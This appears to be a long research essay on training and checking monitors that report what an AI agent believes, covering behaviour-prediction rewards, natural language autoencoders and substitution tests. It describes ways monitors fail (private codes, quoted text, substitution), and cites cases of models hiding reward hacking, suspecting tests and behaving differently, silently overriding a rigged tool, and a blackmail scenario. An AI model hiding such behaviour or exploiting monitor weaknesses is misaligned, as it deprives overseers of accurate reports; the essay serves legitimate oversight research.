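Training a monitor on labelled beliefs works only if somebody knows what the subject believes. Developers know this when they planted the belief themselves, but nobody planted the mistakes that an operator usually most needs explained. For example, an agent may have misread one line of a log an hour before it acted. Asking the agent afterwards doesn't settle what it believed at the time, because a follow-up question lets a model draw inferences it hadn't drawn while working (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

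If people or a strong language model label the agent's beliefs by reading its log, a labeller who knows that the database is live may wrongly write that the agent knew it too. A monitor trained on such labels would learn to substitute the facts for the agent's beliefs.

Developers can avoid belief labels by training monitors on the subject's behaviour and activations, which they can record without interpreting.

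### Rewarding reports that predict behaviour

A developer could give the monitor's report to a second model, the predictor, which forecasts what the agent will do. The developer would then reward the monitor when the forecast is right. Nobody has to decide what the agent believed, because the developer checks the forecast against what the agent does.

In the database example, the developer could go back to the moment before the agent opened the settings file, change one thing, and let the agent run again in a sandbox where it can't delete anything real. These are the forecasts that a sensible predictor would make from a faithful report and from a substituted one:

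| Change to the run | "It believes this is a test copy" | "It knows this is live data" | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |
| The label now reads "live" | Stops | Deletes | Stops |
| The user adds "Keep all live data" | Deletes | Stops | Deletes |

The faithful report earns the reward in all three runs, while the substituted report earns it only in the first. If the agent knew the data was live, correcting the label would change nothing, and a monitor that reported an innocent mistake would lose reward. So this training doesn't teach a monitor to assume that agents are always mistaken.

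The unchanged run can't distinguish the two reports because both lead to the same forecast. A developer who only checked what the agent did next would reward a monitor for substituting the truth for the agent's belief as much as for reporting the belief faithfully. The predictor's inputs must also be limited. If it reads the agent's whole log, it can infer the belief itself, and the report makes no difference. If it has the list of live systems, it may forecast as if the agent knew what is on the list, so that the predictor makes the substitution instead of the monitor.

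The reward can be exact when the subject's behaviour is simple. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to produce flips of 100 named coins, each with its own bias, but told it the biases of only half the coins. They then rewarded it for stating a bias under which its own flips were probable. Suppose a coin is fair, but the model produces 70 heads in 100 flips. Those flips are about 3,700 times as probable under a bias of 0.7 as under 0.5, so the model gets more reward for stating 0.7 than for stating the coin's true bias.

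On coins held out from this training, the R² between the model's stated biases and its own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect fit. The stated biases fitted the true ones about as well (0.63), so the experiment doesn't show what the model would report if it were mistaken about a coin's bias.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

The most developed version of this reward is in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, February 2026). Hase and Potts applied it to a model's own written reasoning and didn't train a separate monitor. Like a monitor's report, the reasoning is meant to let a reader predict what the model will do.

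In the main experiments, a model answers a two-option question with and without a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the options. A predictor reads the question with the cue, along with the model's reasoning and answer, and guesses how the model answers without the cue. If the guess is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. If not, the model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the predictor guesses correctly. Training then makes the faithful versions more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely. The reward doesn't depend on whether the professor was right or worth deferring to.

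Hase and Potts also ran a predictor that saw the answer but not the reasoning, and compared the two:

benefit = F(with reasoning) − F(without reasoning)

F is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Reasoning scores 1 if it turns a wrong guess into a right one, −1 if it turns a right guess into a wrong one, and 0 if it makes no difference. They weighted training examples according to this score. A monitor's developer could use the same comparison to check whether a report improves on what the predictor could guess without it.

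The training worked well for detecting cue-driven answers. Hase and Potts used a score that combined the share of cue-driven answers the predictor caught with the share of other answers it correctly cleared. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, training raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one set, about whether one sentence follows from another, the predictor caught 12% of the cue-driven answers before training and 87% after, with false alarms below 3%. Prompting was much less effective. For Qwen3-235B, the best prompt scored 25 points lower than training.

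The gains were far smaller when the second question differed from the first by more than the missing cue. A language model wrote related questions, for example by asking for the least of something instead of the most. Hase and Potts kept only those on which the model and the predictor gave different answers, so that the predictor couldn't succeed by giving its own answer. This method collects disagreement cases without labelling any beliefs, and it would suit monitors well. But training improved the predictor's accuracy by only about 2 points, and on two of the four sets the improvement came from changes in the model's answers, not from better reasoning.

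Training on cues didn't carry over to these broader questions, or carry over well to cues against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. When Hase and Potts trained directly on such cues, the score rose from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option.

A cue is probably an easy case because the model can learn to look for one kind of influence and mention it. Agents go wrong in many ways, so the 2-point gain is likely a better guide to belief reports than the 35 points in the paper's summary.

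Training also risks changing the wrong model. Pres and colleagues had a model describe which requests it would refuse and rewarded descriptions that matched its behaviour. An auditor model's score at predicting refusals from these descriptions rose from 36% to 92%. When they instead trained the behaviour to match the descriptions, the model's failure rate on a test of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. That is good for safety, but a developer who wants honest belief reports has to keep the subject fixed, because otherwise the subject could change to match a wrong report, which would then be rewarded as accurate.

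### Learning from recorded experiments

Hand-written cues provide a narrow range of data. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated the search for behaviour worth explaining. Their system runs a subject on tens of thousands of prompts, has another model pick out surprising responses, and tests possible causes by editing the prompt and rerunning the subject.

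One of the surprises was that Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, claiming that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9. That call actually adds 2 to a random whole number from 0 to 9, so it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigating model renamed the arguments `a` and `b`. Evidently Gemma had relied on the argument names and not on the arithmetic. A monitor that attributed its own reading of the function to Gemma would have predicted that renaming the arguments would make no difference.

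An investigation costs one or two dollars, and the answer to each training question comes from running the subject. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, including on a kind of prompt that wasn't in the training data, and ended up predicting about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the transcripts.

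They also trained Qwen3-8B to predict Llama-3.1-8B and the reverse. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. This suggests that a monitor doesn't have to be a copy of its subject to learn from the subject's behaviour.

But these models answered yes or no, and a belief report has to put the belief into words. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations. On new investigations, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims were often wrong.

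In July 2026, Transluce published a plan to do this on a far larger scale. Transluce would write experiments on a subject as short programs, run them, and train an oversight model to predict the recorded outputs. One program might give the subject coding tasks with and without a note that they are a safety evaluation, and record how much worse the work gets. In the database example, a program could run the agent with each version of the label and record whether it deletes. The target is about 100,000 programs with 10,000 inputs each, or a billion runs. Later stages would train the model to reason about harder questions and to answer people in ordinary language.

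Recorded outputs are useful for training belief reports because they don't contain a labeller's opinion about what the subject was thinking, but they can still contain a judge's opinion. One of Transluce's example programs, `revealed_belief`, gives the subject a conversation with incidental hints that the user is, for instance, a journalist or an AI engineer. It continues with neutral messages, then has a judge model decide which profession the subject's replies assume. If the judge could see the hints, it might infer the profession itself, and the program would record that inference as the subject's belief.

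The July document is a plan that describes what Transluce hopes to see at each stage, and it reports no results. In a September talk, *Oversight Foundation Models*, Steinhardt (2026) announced initial results with oversight models of up to 1.1 trillion parameters. The hard task named in the talk's abstract is eliciting rare behaviour, so it is still an open question whether such a model would report a mistaken belief correctly.

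### Rebuilding an activation from its description

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder, an activation reader that learns without any questions and answers about what activations mean. Its two models start as copies of the subject. The verbalizer describes a single activation in a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that nobody can check a description directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. Anthropic instead measures how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original.

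Training minimises the squared error between the original and the rebuilt activation:

L = E_h E_{z ~ AV(·|h)} [ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

Here h is an activation from the subject, scaled to length 1, z is a description of h that the verbalizer AV writes, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate of h from z. The two E's stand for averages over activations and over descriptions.

Untrained copies of the subject write nonsense when given an activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with supervised training. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 pieces of text and asked it which features a language model would be using to predict the next words. They trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.

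The next stage uses reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a smaller reconstruction error. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's style close to its original one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure progress by the fraction of variance explained:

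FVE = 1 − L / E_h ‖h − h̄‖²

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation h̄. If that error is 0.5 and the autoencoder's is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Supervised training reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This loss could penalise substitution, because it doesn't depend on the truth about the database. If the agent trusts the label, its activation should differ from the activation of an agent that knows the data is live. A description that wrongly mentions live data would push the reconstruction towards the second agent's activation. For activations of length 1, the squared error is 2 − 2c, where c is their cosine similarity. If the two agents' activations have a similarity of 0.98, an otherwise perfect description would have an error of 0.04 if it named the wrong belief. The penalty is small because the two agents'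 computations are mostly the same.

This training doesn't guarantee that descriptions will report the subject's beliefs, partly because of text inversion. The reconstructor is built from the subject's early and middle layers, so if the description quotes the label, the reconstructor can process the words much as the subject did and arrive at a similar activation, even if the description never mentions what the agent concluded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did see descriptions that quoted the input, though many inputs were too long to copy in full because descriptions had to stay under 500 tokens (words or parts of words).

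A more basic problem is that the loss doesn't depend on what words mean. Let π be a rule that swaps "live" and "test copy" wherever they occur. Suppose the verbalizer applies π to everything it writes, and the reconstructor applies π again before rebuilding. The second swap undoes the first:

AR(π(π(z))) = AR(z)

Every error stays the same, but every report about the database is now false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves the general result that no reconstruction score can certify what a monitor learns from reading the descriptions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the same point philosophically, arguing that a sentence can pick out an activation and still describe it wrongly.

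The descriptions therefore stay in ordinary English because of the supervised start and the penalty for drifting away from it. That start relied on Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking, so it reintroduces a labeller's view. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites an experiment in which researchers started an autoencoder on implausible claims. That autoencoder rebuilt activations nearly as well as a normal one, although judges found about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

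Private codes seem to occur in practice, but not often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their descriptions, shuffled the order of points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly each time. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found codes in small models trained on artificial stories whose content he knew exactly. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to depend on some false wording. A replacement reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output mostly did not depend on the coded wording, but it still used the true claims.

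### Russian replies and a rigged calculator

Anthropic has used autoencoders to examine its own models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a distressed user whose message mentioned vodka. The autoencoders' descriptions indicated that the model had represented the user as a native Russian speaker even before it reached the word "vodka". When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

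The same pattern appeared in five conversations, each with a different language, which suggested that the model had learned to look for a user's "real" first language. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. The descriptions of a belief the subject held on spurious evidence had led them to this cause.

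This case is some of the better evidence that a reader can report a mistaken belief without training on labelled beliefs, though a reader may not have been needed. Karvonen and colleagues took the four published cases in which autoencoders had helped to explain a behaviour, described each behaviour to Claude Opus without its cause, and found that it could guess the cause in all four. An investigator could likewise have guessed from the Russian replies alone that faulty data was the cause, but the reader's descriptions gave a reason to check that guess first.

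In the other case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 while reading the problem and relied on that instead of the tool. The descriptions mentioned deception only where the model wrote its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. A separate technique, which traces how parts of a network influence an output, also showed that the earlier answer had more influence than the tool's.

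This case helps distinguish a lie from a habit, but it can't rule out substitution. Because the subject was right about the sum, a reader that ignored the activations and did the arithmetic itself would also have reported that the subject believed the answer was 491.

A similar doubt applies to a more impressive result. Anthropic had an auditing agent examine a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the models that grade AI responses, and to hide this. Without access to the training data, the agent identified this motive 12 to 15% of the time with an autoencoder, compared with less than 3% with other tools. But the autoencoder started as a copy of the trained model, so its weights contained what that model had learned about the flaws. This isn't a problem when the goal is to find out what a model has learned, but it makes the autoencoder's output weaker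 evidence of what the model was thinking at a particular moment.

### How many of the details are true

Autoencoders' descriptions often contain made-up claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on ordinary text, using a smaller Claude model to split each description into claims and check them. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description identified the subject correctly but named a source that the passage never mentioned.

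They then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. Deleting true claims raised it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims that fitted the topic raised it more than deleting unrelated false ones. So the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones to some extent. The differences held on average but were noisy within a single text, so the error is a weak test of any particular claim.

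Deleting a claim also doesn't show whether its content matters, since a false claim on the right topic can improve the reconstruction. Dingeto replaced individual claims with false ones in descriptions from a published autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The rebuilt activation got noticeably worse for only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims. He treats this as a lower bound because the test misses some claims that matter. Even so, the general topic seems to account for most of the reconstruction score. In the database example, "an agent is cleaning up storage" is the topic, and whether the agent believes the database is live is a detail.

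*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the source text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93% of the claims in descriptions from four published autoencoders. One passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three different names, all wrong.

That figure could include correct reports of things the subject had concluded for itself, because Lek and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if the text didn't state or imply it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models and saw unsupported claims increase as reconstruction improved. The studies used different models and counted claims differently, but better reconstruction didn't make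 the details more reliable in either one.

Anthropic's researchers cope with this by looking for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several points in a text, which are more often true. But this doesn't help much against substitution, because a verbalizer can repeat its own knowledge at every point, just as an oracle can in repeated answers.

Another remedy is to reward accuracy directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a judge that rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised false ones during the last 50 steps of training. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate. They used the judge only at the end because applying it throughout a long training run had made the descriptions vague. For belief reports, the judge should check only claims about what the text contains, because it might otherwise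 penalise a correct report that the agent had misread the text.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training can remove useful information from the descriptions. Descriptions of a model doing mathematics without writing out its steps mentioned plausible methods more often early in training, then less often as reconstruction kept improving. The researchers suggest that details more useful for reconstructing the activation replaced the methods.

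### What each reward lets through

| | Behaviour prediction | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| What earns the reward | A report from which another model can predict what the subject does | A description from which another model can rebuild the subject's activation |
| Why substitution can cost reward | A mistaken subject acts on its mistake | The mistake leaves a trace in the activation |
| What gets through | A wrong belief that predicts the same behaviour, or a forecast with no belief in it | Quoted text, false details that barely affect the error, private codes |
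| What it requires | Realistic reruns of the subject | Access to activations and two more models to train |

A monitor trained to predict behaviour gets the same reward for "It will stop if the label changes" as for "It believes the label". The developer can require the report to state a belief, but the reward doesn't ensure that the agent holds that belief. An agent that believes the label and an agent that thinks the orders have moved to a new database will both delete the old one, and only an experiment that changes the label or the record of the move can show which belief is behind the deletion. Rerunning an agent in a convincing copy of a company's systems is also expensive, and an agent that suspects a test may behave differently.

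Reconstruction doesn't require anyone to think of the right experiment, which was its advantage in the Russian case. But descriptions that rebuild activations well don't necessarily help predict behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 predict the effects of prompt edits with and without access to an autoencoder, and it did no better with access. Activation oracles didn't help either. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

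An activation sometimes contains information that the verbalizer's description omits. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* found that a simple probe could detect from the activation whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Reconstruction training evidently gave the verbalizer too little incentive to include it.

A developer could combine the two methods. If an autoencoder's output suggests that the agent believes the database is a test copy, the developer could check this by rerunning the agent with a corrected label. The developer could also reward a single report both for predicting behaviour and for helping to rebuild the activation. This would discourage reports that only quote text, which wouldn't predict behaviour, or only forecast behaviour, which wouldn't be enough to rebuild the activation. Nobody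 appears to have trained a monitor this way. The training data would still need many disagreement cases, but nobody would have to label the beliefs in them.

Neither reward depends on whether the subject's belief is true, which makes them suitable for belief reports but unable to train the truth verdict.

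## How to check that a monitor reports the subject's belief

A monitor and its subject usually agree, so overall accuracy is weak evidence about whether the monitor substitutes its own beliefs for the subject's. Suppose they disagree on 4% of items. A monitor that correctly reports every shared belief, but only 35% of the subject's beliefs that it disagrees with, still scores 97.4%. A test has to score the disagreements separately and then establish where the correct answers came from.

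### Four cells

For each item, the tester needs the truth, the subject's belief and the monitor's own answer. A developer can collect all three in the same way as for training. The tester should choose facts and subjects that weren't in the monitor's training data, since the monitor might otherwise repeat a belief it has memorised.

The items then fall into four cells, depending on who is right. A monitor that always substitutes would do the following:

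| Subject | Monitor | What the monitor reports as the subject's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The subject's belief, by coincidence |
| Wrong | Right | The truth, so the subject looks better informed than it was |
| Right | Wrong | The monitor's mistake, so a well-informed subject looks mistaken |
| Wrong | Wrong | The subject's belief if they share the mistake, otherwise a different mistake |

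Items on which both are right can't expose substitution, but they do catch a monitor that has learned to expect mistakes and invents them. The disagreement cases are all the items on which exactly one of the two is right, plus those on which they are wrong in different ways. If there are N disagreement cases, and the monitor reports the subject's belief in C of them and its own answer in M, then:

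accuracy on disagreement cases = C / N

substitution rate = M / N

Take an invented monitor that gets 35 of 100 disagreement cases right and gives its own answer in 58. Its accuracy on disagreement cases is 35% and its substitution rate is 58%. The cells might look like this:

| Subject | Monitor | Cases | Subject's belief | Monitor's own answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 60 | 15 | 42 | 3 |
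| Right | Wrong | 30 | 17 | 11 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | | 100 | 35 | 58 | 7 |

This monitor reports its own belief instead of the subject's in 70% of the cases where the monitor is right and the subject is wrong, but in only 37% of the cases where the subject is right. A developer who looked only at the average would underestimate the problem in the first group, which contains the cases an operator most needs explained.

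In the other 7 cases the monitor gave neither answer. It may have misread the log, named a common mistake that this subject hadn't made, answered too vaguely to grade, or said it couldn't tell. None of these is substitution, and training on more disagreements may not fix them. The tester should count "cannot tell" separately, because it is sometimes the right answer. If the monitor answered "cannot tell" in all 58 cases where it now substitutes, its substitution rate would fall to zero but its accuracy would stay at 35%, so the tester needs both numbers.

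Guessing makes both numbers harder to interpret. When the monitor and the subject disagree on a yes-or-no question, any wrong report of the subject's answer matches the monitor's own answer, so a monitor that flipped a coin would have a substitution rate of 50%. With five options, a random pick would match the monitor's own answer 20% of the time. Questions with several plausible answers therefore make it much easier to tell substitution from confusion.

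With a hundred independent cases, a measured rate of 58% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 68%. The range is wider if the cases are twenty rewordings of each of five facts. When Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp tested activation oracles on hidden words, accuracy differed by a factor of about ten from one word to another, so a tester should prefer many different facts to many wordings of a few.

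### Controls

A monitor can still do well on disagreement cases without reading the subject. Five controls help to rule this out:

| Control | What a faithful monitor does | What the control rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subject's log or activations | Answers "cannot tell", or does no better than chance | Answers that come from the question or from the monitor's own knowledge |
| Swap in a subject with a different belief | Reports the new subject's belief | A stock answer for each topic |
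| Keep the text and change the internal state | Changes its report, if it reads activations | Text inversion |
| Give the monitor facts the subject lacks | Changes only its truth verdict | The monitor's extra information leaking into the belief report |
| Use twin items that differ only in the false fact | Reports a different belief for each twin | Lucky guesses and fixed preferences |

The results of removing the data are easiest to interpret when the answer is arbitrary. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp's oracles had to name one of 20 hidden words. Without activations, their input was the same for every word, so they could have been right at most one time in twenty. With activations, all four oracles did better than that. The subject's view of `sorted()` is easier to guess, so the tester has to run the monitor without the data to measure how often it guesses correctly.

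An empty input may confuse a monitor that has never seen one. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* instead gives the monitor evidence that belongs to a different item, which looks normal but is useless. The score with this shuffled evidence is the floor, and the monitor's real evidence earns credit only for what it adds:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

A monitor's gain compares its score with the right evidence to its score with shuffled evidence, so scores of 0.6 and 0.5 give a gain of 20%. In the paper's main test, a language model had to pick the true account of a conversation from a set of accounts, where each false one differed from the true one in one or two claims. Its gain was 92 to 100% when it read the conversation, but when it read an autoencoder's description of the subject's activations, the gain was 12% for one subject and about 25% for another. Monitors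 that read the descriptions were far better at identifying which conversation a description came from. The wrong options in a belief test should therefore be close to the right one (for example, "live" and "test copy"), because a monitor that knows only the topic can reject very different options.

A developer could keep the text the same and change the internal state by fine-tuning two copies of a subject to hold different beliefs about `sorted()` and having both process the same code. The belief may not be active at that moment, as with the facts that Li and colleagues taught their subjects, and a probe can help to check. If the probe can distinguish the two copies by their activations and the monitor can't, the monitor is missing information in the activations. If the probe can't either, "cannot tell" may be the right report. It is always the right report for a monitor that reads only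 text, since both copies give it the same input.

For the control with extra facts, the tester runs the monitor on the same log with and without the list of live systems and measures how often the belief reports change. Some will change by chance, so the tester should also run the monitor twice on identical inputs and subtract the rate at which reports change between those runs.

Twin items build on the paired scenes in the role-playing study. The settings file labels the database a test copy in one twin and an archive that nobody uses in the other. Both labels are false, and the twins are otherwise identical. The monitor should get credit only if it reports the subject's belief correctly in both twins. A monitor that always answers "test copy" would get half the items right but receive no credit.

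The twins must differ in only one respect. Dingeto found that an edit can make the claim it targets look several times more important than it is if the edit also changes other things.

A reader of activations should also be more accurate than a model that has only the text. Bazzani and Mossing tested this by asking Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer, using 32 wordings. With nearly every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read an autoencoder's descriptions of its activations than when it read the text. This is good evidence that a reader can bring out something the subject can't readily report. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so a company could get the same information by having a stronger model read the text. The tests also score answers by whether they are true,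 so they don't cover cases where the subject has misjudged the writer.

### When nobody can observe the belief

These checks work only if the tester knows what the subject believes, and nobody knows this for some of the most important beliefs, such as a model's suspicion that it is being tested. A model with that suspicion may behave better than it would in real use, and it may not mention the suspicion or admit to it when asked.

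Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoder to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test. For each transcript, they took the activations at 50 random points in the model's response, had the autoencoder describe each one, and used a grader to check whether any description indicated this belief. Since they couldn't check the descriptions against the belief itself, they varied three things that ought to strengthen or weaken it.

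In real use, the method flagged 4% of transcripts from Anthropic's internal coding sessions, and both flagged conversations were about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested.

They then computed the difference between the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched prompt without that statement. While the model worked, they added this difference to its activations or subtracted it from them. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it made the autoencoder report awareness of being tested more often, and subtracting it made such reports less frequent.

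Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a formal chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run a sample in the lab and wanted to know which compound it was. The readings fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

The readings changed as they should, which is some evidence in the autoencoder's favor, because a reader that mentioned tests at random would have failed. But Šekrst and Geld object that a state that tracked only how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would change in the same way. The autoencoder might be detecting that state and misreporting it as a belief.

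Substitution is also a possible explanation, because the autoencoder may have reported its own estimate of how much each prompt looked like a test. The steering experiment is harder to explain this way because the prompt stayed the same. However, the researchers derived the added difference from a prompt about testing, so adding it may have introduced the idea of a test without making the model believe it was being tested.

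A tester could also look for disagreement cases, in which the subject mistakes a real task for a test or a test for a real task. The tester would then check whether the monitor's readings match the subject's behaviour or the monitor's own judgment of the prompt. This requires a behaviour that reliably changes when the subject suspects a test, which may be hard to find.

The size of a reading means little by itself. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions, independently of each other, checking 50 points per transcript would wrongly flag 39% of transcripts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The method can also miss awareness. In a test where the model could blackmail someone, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the autoencoder detected this suspicion, and even descriptions of points next to those words didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the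 readings to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is in a test.

### Changing "reward" to "penalty"

Another way to check a reading is to change the state it describes and see whether the subject acts differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, whereas it always gave an odd number when the formula was removed. According to the autoencoder, the model knew that even numbers earned a reward and suspected a test.

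The researchers then edited the autoencoder's descriptions, changing "reward" to "penalty" wherever it appeared. They passed the original description z and the edited one z′ through the reconstructor AR, and added the difference to the model's activation h at a single point in the prompt:

Δ = AR(z′) − AR(z)

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

α sets the strength of the push. With this push, the model gave odd numbers more often than with a push in a random direction, and it still always answered with a number. This result is more informative than the researchers' similar experiment with a poem, where they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the descriptions and the model then often ended its rhyme with "mouse". That edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. Changing "reward" to "penalty" doesn't name any number, so the edit must have affected something the model used to choose one.

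It is less clear that this state was a belief. Šekrst and Geld point out that the model may have responded as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised, so the state could equally be a representation of its instructions or a tendency to produce a certain output. This may not matter much to an operator, since "belief" in a monitor's report means whatever the subject's choices depend on.

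A more serious limitation is that the experiment mainly tests the reconstructor. It shows that the reconstructor turns the words "reward" and "penalty" into activations with suitable effects on the model. The researchers could have written both sentences themselves without reading the model, and the push might have worked just as well. To test the reading, they would also need to edit claims that the autoencoder had made up and show that those edits have less effect.

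The behaviour was also fragile. Changing the size of the reward in the formula greatly changed how often the model gave even numbers, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the setup on Anthropic's public service.

The technique may be more useful for making test items. After the edit, the text still indicates that even numbers earn a reward, but the model acts more as if they bring a penalty. A monitor that relies on text inversion would report the reward, while one that reads the model's state should report the penalty. The test would need a different reader from the autoencoder that produced the edit, because that autoencoder might detect the edit only because it had produced it. Nobody appears to have tried this.

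### Do explanations help to predict behaviour?

*Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) tests explanations against the subject's behavior. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a claim that a specific edit to the prompt would change how often the subject, Gemma-3-27B, behaved in a certain way. They had already run each edit and collected 30 responses. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15, and excluded claims that fell in between.

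Claude predicted the outcome either from the transcript alone or with one of three tools that read activations: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder, or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into labelled features. The researchers repeated the test with two other predictors. These scores are for 1,294 claims, with 0.5 as chance:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
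|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

The tools didn't help the other predictors either, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions worse. An overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings didn't change the result.

Averaging the cells together hides a large effect, which is another reason to score them separately. Access to the natural language autoencoder lowered Claude's accuracy from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and raised it from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. Claude seems to have assumed that the edit would have no effect because the descriptions didn't mention causes.

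A reading can help or mislead. In one case where it helped, Gemma had recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't write text. Claude estimated the chance that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt stressed that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can write from models that can't, and Claude correctly lowered its estimate from 50% to 25%.

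In another case, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned, because the name was the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one. Claude wrongly concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. The autoencoder may have added its own knowledge of who xQc is, though this example can't establish that.

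A belief report could go through the same test. As the researchers acknowledge, anyone who can run the subject could make the edit and observe the result, so the test is a proxy for harder cases in which nobody can do that. A correct report could also fail the test, because knowing that the agent believes the label may not help anyone predict what it would do under an unrelated change.

### Test sets that flatter a method

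Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues warned in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026) that researchers often use unrealistically easy data to test methods for getting the truth out of models. In such data, truth is the most prominent difference between the items, true and false items are equally common, and every item has a definite answer. The team built datasets without these features and tried a range of methods that use either no labels or labels from easier tasks.

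The methods failed most visibly when they could track another feature instead of truth. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy, compared with less than 5 when the prompt contained extra punctuation. When the question was whether a politician's statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts.

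A fair belief test needs many facts that the monitor is certain about. The monitor has to identify what the subject believes while the correct answer is more prominent, and a test made of obscure facts that the monitor doesn't know would remove that difficulty.

Canavan and colleagues trained methods to separate malicious commands from safe ones. When at least 99% of the training commands were safe, only one method scored above 0.75, and it had learned from a separate set of easy examples. Mistaken beliefs are rare in ordinary logs too, so a developer who tests only on a balanced set should also test on one with a realistic share of mistakes.

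The methods were also overconfident. When the researchers mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, every method was about as confident on the opinions as on the maths. Similarly, a monitor could make up a belief when the subject has no view on the question, and a test can reveal this only if it includes such questions.

The experiments used Llama 3.1 models from 2024 without reasoning, so newer models may do better. The researchers' broader worry still applies. People most need these methods where nobody can check the answers, and a failure there can go unnoticed until it does serious harm.

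### What the operator should see

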